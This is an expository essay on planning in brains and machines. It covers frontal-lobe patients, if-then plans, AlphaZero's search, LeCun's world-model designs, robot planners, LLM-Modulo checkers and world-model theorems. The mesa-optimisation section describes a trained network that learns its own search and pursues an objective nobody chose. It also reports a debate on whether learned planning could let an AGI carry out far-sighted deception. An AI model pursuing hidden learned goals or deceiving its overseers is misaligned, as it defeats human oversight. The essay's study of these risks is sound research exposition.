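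Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. A sequencing agent worked out a landing order and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or it calculated that the next one could not arrive on time. Strict decision theory would have required a new calculation whenever the wind changed. The trials were still running when Rao and Georgeff wrote, so their account is evidence that the design could work at this scale, but not that it landed aircraft better than the alternatives.

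The sequencing agent searched for a good order, but the aircraft agents mostly chose among recipes that people had written. Software can therefore carry out a plan without being able to devise one.

### Patients who reason well and fail at errands

Bratman explains why a limited agent would benefit from holding plans. Some of the best evidence on whether people have a distinct ability to do so comes from brain injuries. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) reports tests of three people with injuries involving the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Each scored above 112 on both the verbal and the performance parts of a standard IQ test, where the average is 100, according to *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues,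 2025).

Shallice and Burgess then gave the three patients two sets of simple jobs to organise for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes. In the Six Element Test, the patients had to divide their time between six small tasks. In the Multiple Errands Test, they ran errands on a real shopping street, such as buying a loaf of brown bread, while following rules such as spending as little as possible. All three had severe difficulties, and typically spent too long on one job. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it.

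Three patients is a very small sample, but later studies support the same conclusion. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (2003) reports that an easier version of the errands distinguished a broader range of neurological patients from healthy people, even after allowing for IQ. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reviews results from patients with frontal injuries, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, fully explained their poor scores on some classic frontal-lobe tests, but not on tests of multitasking.

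Z.P., a patient whom Chau and colleagues describe, may be the clearest single case of someone failing to carry out instructions he remembered. He had to respond to an occasional cue while doing something else. He missed it more often than healthy people did, yet could repeat the instructions accurately. He didn't have to devise a plan, so bad planning can't explain why he missed the cue.

Errands are harder to interpret because they require both making a plan and remembering to act on it. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) examined damage to a lower, more central part of the prefrontal cortex, which also disrupts performance on errands. Ten patients with this damage played four-in-a-row, and a search model fitted to their play indicated that they looked less far ahead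 than other people and overlooked more of the board. Some patients may therefore fail at errands because their plans are poor.

Together, these studies are good evidence that high intelligence does not guarantee the ability to carry out a plan. They don't establish that the two are independent. Showing that would also require evidence of people who reason badly but carry out plans reliably, and no one looked for such people in these studies.

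### If-then plans and missed deadlines

Healthy people also fail to do what they intend. Across 422 studies, the average correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in what people did.

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to achieve a goal when they decide in advance what will prompt them to act. A goal intention names only the result, as in "I intend to exercise more". An implementation intention is an if-then plan that adds a cue and a response, such as "If I get home from work, then I will put on my running shoes." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that this creates a strong link between the cue and the action, so that the cue triggers the action. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of d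 = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of that size would put the average person with an if-then plan ahead of about 74% of those without one.

The newest meta-analysis covers 642 tests and finds effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. At the lower end, the average planner would do better than only about 61% of the comparison group. The effects were larger when plans had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

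If-then plans work by making execution less deliberate. The person does the thinking beforehand and later reacts to a cue, so when she acts she is following something close to a policy. Rao and Georgeff's prewritten plans have the same form, with a trigger and a response. The cue in an if-then plan may also supply the kind of prompt that Shallice and Burgess's patients lacked.

People often underestimate how long their plans will take. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the standard experiments on this "planning fallacy" in 1994. In one of them, 37 psychology students estimated when they would finish their final-year theses. On average they predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took an average of 55.5 days, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

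When Buehler and his colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, the students talked mostly about how the work would go and seldom about similar jobs in the past. They kept at the goal for weeks, even after their own deadlines had passed, so this is a failure of forecasting more than of commitment.

### Planning as a stock of social routines

The blogger Elias Schmied argues that people have no general ability to plan far ahead. He thinks what looks like one is a collection of separate routines they have picked up from others.

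Schmied's best argument is that the reward in long-term planning comes so late that the brain would struggle to learn which action earned it. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead does thousands of other things before eating it. Approval from other people comes much sooner, so Schmied thinks people adopt far-sighted behaviour largely because they want to be a certain kind of person, such as a diligent or clever one. On his account, a teenager comparing universities is mostly doing what teenagers at that stage do. Such routines tend to serve people's goals because, over many generations, people copied those who succeeded.

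Some of the evidence fits this account well. Beginners at new board games relied on familiar rules of thumb, and if-then planning is itself a routine that an experimenter can teach in a sentence. Laboratory studies of search don't refute the account, because Schmied's claim is about plans whose results take weeks or years to appear, which experimenters have studied much less. When a reader objected that he could get better at solitaire alone in a room, Schmied agreed, because solitaire gives quick feedback.

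The frontal patients are harder for Schmied to explain. They could presumably still shop and ask for directions, but they could not keep track of several jobs and return to each in time. People with a stock of routines also need a way to recall the right one when nothing in view prompts it, and that ability seems to be general, since it applies to errands of any kind. Schmied could reply that holding intentions is different from inventing long plans.

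The argument about delayed rewards also has a gap, because a person can choose a whole sequence of actions without having been rewarded for it. If one friend tells her that the bakery needs a week's notice and another tells her that the party is on the 20th, she can work out for herself that she must order by the 13th.

Another reader gave a longer example. He wanted to live in the United Kingdom, so he worked out which visa suited him, when he would need it, and therefore which day to ask his supervisor to let him graduate. He estimated his chances by reading about earlier applications, and wrote his own to suit the way he thought officials marked them. Schmied replied that the reader had absorbed the necessary facts and habits because he wanted to be someone who knows how to get things done. That may explain why he had those facts and habits, but it doesn't explain how he combined them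 for a case that was partly new.

Almost any plan contains something the planner learned from others, so Schmied can answer most examples in the same way. He concedes that ideas as abstract as his are usually not strictly falsifiable. A fair test would need a task that lasted for weeks, had no familiar script and gave feedback only at the end. Schmied also agrees with a reader that strong planning abilities can be dangerous whether an agent learns them or has them built in.

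## The case for building a planner into the machine

Engineers who want a machine to plan can train a network and hope that the ability appears, or they can write the planner themselves. Most of those who prefer to write it would hand-code only the procedure that compares possible futures before the machine acts. They would let the machine learn nearly everything else, including the kind of knowledge that engineers used to code by hand.

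### Learners and solvers

Geffner argues from the history of AI. From the 1960s to the 1980s, researchers wrote programs that behaved intelligently on chosen examples but failed on cases the programmers had not foreseen. Many researchers then turned to learners and solvers, which both use general methods. Only a solver can take on a problem unlike any earlier one, because it works from a model of that problem's actions and their effects.

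A solver still faces the explosion in the number of action sequences, with no experience to guide its search. Planners guide the search by solving an easier version of the same problem. In the simplification that Geffner considers most useful, actions can make new facts true but never make old ones false. Suppose a van must collect a parcel from a shop, deliver it to a house and return to the depot. The real plan takes five actions: drive to the shop, load, drive to the house, unload and drive back. In the easier version the van still counts as being at the depot after it leaves, so four actions are enough. The planner uses four as its estimate of how many actions remain, and makes a new estimate for each situation it considers.

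The same procedure works for parcels, blocks or anything else that someone can describe in the planner's language. According to Geffner, a network can learn such estimates for every situation within one problem, but it can't learn a function that gives them for all problems. He also describes a puzzle in which a program must find a green block among several towers without being given its location. A planner worked out a simple routine from one arrangement: move along the table, and go up and down each tower on the way. That routine works for any number of blocks in any arrangement.

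In 2018, Geffner objected that a network's input has a fixed size, which suits a chessboard but not a puzzle with any number of blocks. That objection is much weaker now that language models accept text of widely varying length. Solvers also have a serious weakness, because someone has to supply a model of the problem. Nobody has written down all the facts and actions involved in getting a child ready for school, and a solver can't start without them. Geffner wants learners and solvers tightly integrated.

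### Search guided by a learned intuition

The best-known combination of the two is AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that David Silver and colleagues described in 2017 and 2018. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. For any position, its network gives a probability P to each legal move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The engineers wrote a search procedure around the network, called Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

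1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest score, Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has followed it, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c controls how much the program explores.
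2. **Expansion.** When the program reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. **Evaluation.** The network gives the new position a value and gives probabilities to the moves from it.
4. **Backup.** The program includes this value in the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

Suppose there are three legal moves, the search has run four times from this position, and c is 1. Since √4 = 2, the scores are:

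| Move | P | Times followed | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The program follows B. The position after B is already in the tree, so the program uses the same rule to choose the opponent's reply, which leads to a new position. The network values that position at −0.45 for the program's side, because the reply is strong. B's average falls from 0.15 to (0.15 − 0.45)/2 = −0.15. On the next round the scores are about 0.44 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.22 for C, so the search returns to A. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has followed most often.

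The search also improves the network. After hundreds of rounds, the counts are usually a better guide to good moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to predict them, along with the result of the game. The improved network makes later searches better. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The network plays well without the search, but the full program is much stronger.

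AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move. Its successor MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, learns a world model instead. One part of the network turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, another predicts the next list and any reward after an action, and a third supplies move probabilities and values. The network is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, so the numbers needn't describe the board in a way a person would recognise. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

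MuZero is strong evidence that engineers can build in the search and let the program learn the rest. But games suit this method unusually well, because the program can practise millions of times at no risk, it chooses from a short list of actions, and the score shows how well it did.

### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to extend this kind of planning to the physical world. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out a design. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, an actor module proposes actions, and a world model predicts how an action would change that state. A cost module then scores how undesirable each predicted state is. The designers fix part of this score, and the machine learns the rest by learning to predict future scores.

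The machine can operate in two modes. In the reactive mode, the actor goes straight from the perceived state to an action, so it follows a policy. In the planning mode, it looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost:

(a₀, …, a_{T−1})* = argmin Σ C(s_t), summed over t = 1 to T, where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

Here f is the world model, C is the cost, and argmin means the sequence of actions that makes the sum smallest. The machine carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Because movements can vary continuously, the actor doesn't need to build a tree. It can calculate which small change to the actions would lower the cost, make that change, and repeat. LeCun also suggests training the reactive policy on the results of planning, so that a skill that at first required planning becomes automatic.

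The world model is the hardest part to build. LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that he spent about ten years failing to predict video pixel by pixel. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on their hand, it will fall, but nobody can predict exactly which way. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of the next state and can leave out unpredictable details.

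Planning would also take place at several levels. A person planning a trip to Paris starts with a step like getting to the airport rather than with muscle movements, and that step becomes the goal of a more detailed plan. This can save a great deal of search. The commuter faced about 3.5 billion routes through twenty junctions with three options each. If a high-level planner chooses among three options at each of four stages, and a lower-level planner then works out the five junctions within each stage, together they consider only 81 + 4 × 243 = 1,053 sequences of choices. This helps only if the high-level planner picks stages that the lower-level one can carry out. LeCun's paper left open how a machine would learn to pick such stages. *VJEPA* (2026) describes his hierarchical design as a blueprint with no concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

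### Why LeCun thinks language models can't do this

LeCun's main complaint is that developers are building agents that act without predicting what their actions will do. He repeated it in an April 2026 lecture, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of such prediction and produce an answer without searching for one, and that chain of thought is a very inefficient workaround.

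Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, since a language model can easily write that a dropped pen will fall. A weaker version is true of the standard design, in which nothing makes the model predict the results of several actions and compare them before it acts. Training could still produce such a procedure.

LeCun also argues that text alone will never be enough, because a young child takes in as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly a byte per second in each of two million fibres, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The same amount of text would take a person some 400,000 years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn from an experience, and people born blind also learn to plan. The argument also concerns only what to train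 on, so someone could accept it and still train a purely reactive policy on video.

LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. This is a large concession, because a long proof or program also requires choices between approaches and many steps that depend on earlier ones. He also has a commercial interest in the dispute, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

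### Robots that plan with learned world models

Researchers have now built parts of LeCun's design. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, receives a picture of the desired result and looks for the actions that minimise

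E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z is the network's representation of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, P is the predicted representation after T actions, and z_g is the representation of the goal picture. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest E, and samples again near them. After several rounds, the arm carries out the first action and the planner starts again.

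The arm worked in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. It always reached a target position, and it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It did better at picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, but for that task the researchers did the high-level planning by supplying two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. In one set of tests, the planner looked only one action ahead.

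*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that without the extra pictures, the arm never succeeded with V-JEPA 2-AC's original planner. The arm must reach for the cup before moving it, and reaching can make the scene look less like the goal. A second world model that predicted further ahead solved much of the problem by generating subgoals for the first. The table also includes π₀.₅, a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

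| System | Goal | Cup moved | Box moved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Three pictures | 80% | 65% | Assran and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One picture | 0% | 0% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with a second level | One picture | 70% | 60% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 68% | 36% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |

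The policy without a planner nearly matched the two-level system on the cup, though its developers had used far more training data. Another comparison fits the solver argument better. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled the single-level design to 8 billion parameters. Given one goal picture, their robot grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and moved them to a new place in 27%. π₀.₅ achieved 53% on the last task, which is common in its training data, but only 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it scored poorly on these two tasks because verbs like "lift" are rare in that data. A planner that compares pictures doesn't depend on the verb. But the two systems received their goals in different forms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

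Long tasks remain difficult even with a hierarchy. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors build up. If each step had a 95% chance of being accurate enough, all 20 steps of a forecast would be accurate enough about 36% of the time. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, a single-level planner succeeded 84% of the time when the goal was 25 time steps away and 17% when it was 75 away. With a second level, success still fell from 89% to 61%. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) also reports that a single-level model fails on long Push-T tasks, and attributes the failure to compounding errors and the growth of the search.

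When Zholus and colleagues trained their models to predict ten steps from their own outputs instead of two, success at reaching around an obstacle rose steadily with the computing power used in training. But the fitted curves suggest that prediction accuracy is already close to its limit with the present data and training method.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which has LeCun as a senior author, came closest to his original hierarchy. Each level learns its own representation and predicts further ahead than the one below. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher levels retained the robot's position but lost the details of its legs. A single-level planner succeeded in 18% of trials, while a three-level planner succeeded in 73% and used less computation during planning. When Zhang and colleagues kept the single-level planner and used a higher level's representation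 only to measure distance to the goal, the three-level model succeeded in at most 22% of trials, so most of the gain depended on planning through subgoals.

The machine learned what to represent at each level, but the engineers chose how many levels there were and how far ahead each one predicts. Variable-length stages, like "get to the airport", are future work. On Push-T the three-level version did badly, probably because the training episodes were too short. Zhang and colleagues also tested their system on videos of real robots, but only by comparing its planned movements with an expert's.

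Another limitation is that the goal has to be given as a picture. A picture can show where a cup should go, but it would be hard to show a successful meeting that way. *FF-JEPA* (2026) removes the need for a goal picture by training a second model to predict the next subgoal, though its results on Push-T are preliminary.

Planning can also be slow. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action in one test. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces the repeated optimisation in hierarchical planning with a single pass through a network that proposes action sequences, then selects the best one. This returns much of the planner's work to learned intuition, leaving the planner only to choose among a few good guesses.

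### A language model with outside checkers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposes keeping the language model but having other programs check its plans. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model retrieves plans that resemble ones in its training data. They found that GPT-4 seldom produced a working plan on its own and did worse when they renamed the actions and objects, a change that does not affect a conventional planner.

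They distinguish knowing about plans from assembling one that works. A language model can list what a wedding needs, but in a usable plan, no step can prevent another. In tests on colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, GPT-4 did worse when asked to check its own answers, because it rejected correct ones.

In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. "Hard" critics check, for example, whether each action is possible at that point in the plan and whether the plan stays within budget. "Soft" critics assess style and preferences, and may be language models. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller sends the objections back to the language model, which proposes another. People help build the critics' model of each domain and specify the problem, but they don't guide the language model between attempts.

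The hard critics must be sound, which means they never approve a plan that fails according to their model of the domain. Even with sound critics, the system succeeds only if a correct plan is proposed. If one proposal in ten were correct and each attempt were independent, the system would find a correct plan within 15 attempts 79% of the time. If only one in 200 were correct, it would do so 7% of the time. The system's actual results varied in a similar way. Within 15 rounds, it solved 82% of problems about stacking blocks and 70% of those about delivering packages, but only about 10% of block problems with misleading names. On a set of travel-planning problems, adding critics raised the success rate with GPT-3.5 Turbo about sixfold, from 0.7% for the best earlier methods to only around 4%.

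These language models are now old, and newer reasoning models do much better on such tests, but the argument for outside checkers doesn't depend on those scores. A sound checker can guarantee that a particular plan is valid, which a model that is right 95% of the time still can't do.

A checker's guarantee applies only to the problem it is given. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that passed all 42 of its own tests but still missed errors, because the language model it was checking had supplied the wrong subproblems. Imperfect checkers also get worse as the search gets larger, because a larger search finds more plans that score well only because of the checker's mistakes. Reddy (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyses a simple case in which a system generates candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores correlate with true quality at ρ, the system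 needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect checker choosing from N. With ρ = 0.5, it would need 10,000 candidates to match a perfect checker choosing from 10.

LeCun's planner carries the same risk. It chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost, but that cost may be low only because the world model is wrong about those actions, in which case more search would find worse plans.

### What a built-in planner is supposed to add

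These researchers disagree about what to build, but they all predict that systems without a designed planner or an outside checker will remain unreliable on problems that are both long and unlike those they were trained on, even as the systems grow larger. Those who expect planning to emerge from training deny this, and those who think skilled action needs little planning doubt that such problems require much search. The designed-planner view also implies that a machine should be able to pursue a new goal without retraining, and that more search time should help most when its first guess is poor.

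The claim that a machine can't plan without a built-in planner is harder to defend. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system which spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning properly, since some problems need far more computation than others. But a chain of thought provides the extra computation. They reply that this changes the original task, which is true, but the change matters little to a user who wants a correct plan.

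The stronger claim is that a built-in planner is more reliable, because engineers can inspect a search procedure they wrote, give it more time, and in some domains prove that its answers are correct. Most of those domains, such as board games, formal proofs and scheduling, have exact rules. Nobody knows how to write a sound checker for a plan to run a company or settle a family quarrel, and no learned world model can yet stand in for one. The real robots in these experiments move cups and open drawers. They replan after almost every movement, and no task requires them to keep to a plan until the next day.

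## The case that planning is learned without being built in

AlphaZero searches because its engineers wrote a search procedure. Some researchers expect that training on hard and varied problems will produce such a procedure inside a network even if nobody intends it. They often cite evolution as a precedent, since people can plan even though nobody designed a planner for the human brain.

### Why training might produce search

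*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training process is an optimiser by this definition because it searches through settings of a network's parameters, and the paper calls it the base optimiser. The trained network may contain only heuristics, which are rules that worked well in training. But it could also run its own search each time it acts, which would make it a mesa-optimiser.

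Good results don't show that a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because its designers searched for a good design, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues think that training is more likely to produce search when the network faces many different situations. Training can either tune the network's response to each kind of situation or build a search that works out a response on the spot. In their simple model, the total effort behind each response is

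(P − f(x))/N + x

where P is the effort that goes into training, N is the number of kinds of situation, x is the effort the network puts into searching when it acts, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build that search. They measure effort in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still in the running.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 20 bits to each response uses 400 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each response 1,000/10 = 100 bits, and building the search gives 600/10 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 bits, and building the search gives 600/100 + 20 = 26. Building the search gives more bits per response when there are more than 20 kinds.

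The model assumes that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy, which is seldom true. Beginners seemed to use much the same rule of thumb across more than a hundred new board games. If one rule covers many situations, N is effectively much smaller and heuristics may be enough. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model with questionable assumptions.

They also argue that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. A route through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits to write down. A program that searches for a route might take a few hundred characters, however large the maze is. If training favours simple solutions, as it seems to for neural networks, it might produce a network that searches for routes even if that network only ever sees one maze.

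Training may never produce a complete search algorithm, because it usually improves a network in small steps and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none. Any penalty on running time also favours heuristics over search, because training can work them out in advance. Memory favours search, because it lets a network save intermediate results and continue a calculation over several steps.

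These arguments don't establish how likely a network is to learn search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a network was a mesa-optimiser, because networks were difficult to inspect and "optimiser" had no precise general definition. Researchers have since begun examining trained networks for evidence of search.

A network that learns to search may also learn an objective different from the one used in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might plan an efficient route to a chair, and so pursue a goal that nobody chose.

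### Learning that happens within a task

In *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (Conjecture, 2023), Lee Sharkey argues that reinforcement learning (RL) already normally produces some learned optimisation, which is in effect a second learning procedure that runs inside the trained network. An agent's parameters can stay fixed while its activations keep track of what has worked so far, and the agent can adapt its behaviour accordingly. For example, an agent that finds a dead end in an unfamiliar maze might remember it and try another corridor.

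Sharkey gives four conditions for this. The agent's observations must carry information about reward and about its past actions, it must have a lasting memory, and it must train on a range of tasks. He thinks most interesting training meets all four. Even a single maze becomes a range of tasks if the agent starts from different places, and an agent without internal memory can learn to use its surroundings as memory.

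Adapting to a task is not the same as planning. Sharkey connects the two through a theoretical result about what this kind of training approximates. If the hidden facts about a task can take only a limited number of values, the result is

P(a | h) = Σ P(a | ψ, h) × P(ψ | h), summed over ψ

where h is what the agent has observed and done so far, ψ is one possibility for the hidden facts, and a is the best action. Suppose the commuter has heard that some ferries may be out of service. Given what she knows, there is a 70% chance that the ferry is the best choice and a 30% chance that the bridge is. The formula gives the ferry a probability of 0.7.

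An agent could compute this by planning, that is, by imagining several likely states of the world, working out where each action would lead in each, and weighing the results. It could also learn to associate familiar signs, such as an empty quay, directly with the 0.7, without planning. Sharkey accepts that either could happen and describes his evidence for learned planning as weak.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that he expects future AGIs to have a planning procedure written by people. He accepts that some planning may arise without one, but doubts it would be enough for a system to carry out dangerous, far-sighted deception. He also concedes that evolution is a counterexample in principle. Sharkey leans the other way, because general methods that use more computation have often beaten hand-built ones, and a learned planner might do so too. Byrnes thinks a learned planner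 would be much worse than a hand-built one. Both describe these views as hunches, and they disagree mainly about how good learned planning could become.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more definite result in *General agents contain world models*. Their world has a finite number of situations, and the agent always sees which one it is in and can get from any one to any other. At least two actions are available, and the odds of each outcome of an action in a given situation never change. The agent is a deterministic rule that takes its history and a goal and returns an action.

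A simple goal is to reach a situation or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a composite goal can be a choice between sequences. For example, a repair robot might have to either fix a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

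The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate the odds of every result from the agent's choices alone. If p is the true chance that an action in some situation leads to a certain result, the estimate p̂ satisfies

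|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent gets better or can handle deeper goals. Together, the estimates make up a world model.

Suppose a machine chooses the commuter's transport, and an observer wants to learn from its choices how often the ferry is quick. The true figure is 70%. The observer picks a number k and asks the machine to give a signal and then take the ferry ten times. The machine meets its goal if it sounds its horn and at most k crossings are quick, or if it flashes its lights and more than k are quick. It can't affect the ferry, so it does best by giving the signal for the more likely result.

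| k | Chance of at most k quick crossings | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash lights |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash lights |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Sound horn |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Sound horn |

The observer raises k one step at a time and watches only the first action. A perfect machine switches to the horn at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten crossings gives an estimate of 0.7. If δ is 0.5, the machine may choose the less likely result if it is at least half as likely as the other. The machine could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. This goal has a depth of 21, one subgoal for the signal and two for each crossing, so the formula allows an error of up to about 0.2. With 100 crossings, the limit falls to about 0.065.

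This method doesn't work for goals that the agent must meet in a single step. If the observer asks only for a quick crossing this morning, the machine only has to pick the route that is more likely to be quick, not work out how much more likely it is. It would choose the ferry whether the ferry was quick 70% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't narrow down the odds at all from an agent's choices on such goals, even if the choices are perfect. An agent that pursues only immediate results therefore doesn't need a world model.

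### From having a model to planning with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that learns to handle a wide range of long tasks must also learn a world model. This weakens one argument for designing a planner, which is that ordinary training would leave out the necessary knowledge. But they see the result as a reason to build the model explicitly, since the agent will have to learn one either way.

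The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose. The ferry machine could store the right first action for each value of k in a short list. An observer could still recover the 70% from the machine's choices, even though the machine never simulated a crossing.

Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Storing an answer for each would be impractical, so an agent that could handle them all would have to work out most of its answers when it needed them, perhaps by search. This reasoning is suggestive, and close to Hubinger and colleagues' argument that search is a compact way to store a policy, but the agent might instead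 compute its answers through learned shortcuts that don't compare possible futures.

The experiment in Richens and colleagues' paper can't show that ordinary training produces a world model either, because the researchers designed their agents to have one and plan with it. The experiment is evidence that their method can extract such a model. They trained agents in a random world with 20 situations and 5 actions, then recovered the odds from the agents' choices. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of experience to 0.034 after 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

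Cifuentes extends the theorem to worlds the agent can see only in part, and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, his proof requires δ below one half. The ferry example shows why some limit is needed. A machine that chose between the horn and the lights by tossing a coin would succeed half the time for any k, which is at least half the best possible chance. It would meet the bound at δ = 0.5 without containing any information about ferries. Cifuentes also proves a version of the original theorem that requires success on far fewer goals.

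Another difficulty is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its present situation and its goal will break any given regret bound on some sufficiently deep goal. For such agents, the original guarantee can't hold at every depth. Lu and colleagues instead ask which parts of the world an agent models accurately. An agent that shops online may know little about most of a website, but it has to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order.

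Lu and colleagues prove that good performance on goals that isolate one such step implies an accurate estimate of that step's odds. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. However, their main procedure takes the true odds as an input, so it can check an agent's model only where those odds are already known.

A future AGI will probably be uneven, as people are. These results make it likely that it would accurately model the parts of the world its long tasks depend on. They don't show whether it would use those models to search for plans, or have the capacity to do so.

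### How much planning fits in one pass

Most language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens so far in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Some calculations can't easily be split into parallel parts. To work out where a ten-move plan leads, for example, a planner may need the result of the ninth move before it can calculate the tenth.

Computer scientists describe the limit by how the required work grows with the size of the problem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results for transformers that write no intermediate text place them within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however large the input, provided the circuits don't grow too fast in size. Most researchers believe many problems with efficient step-by-step solutions lie outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

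Transformers can solve more problems as they write more steps in a chain of thought. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analysed this effect in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input (its square or cube, for instance), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

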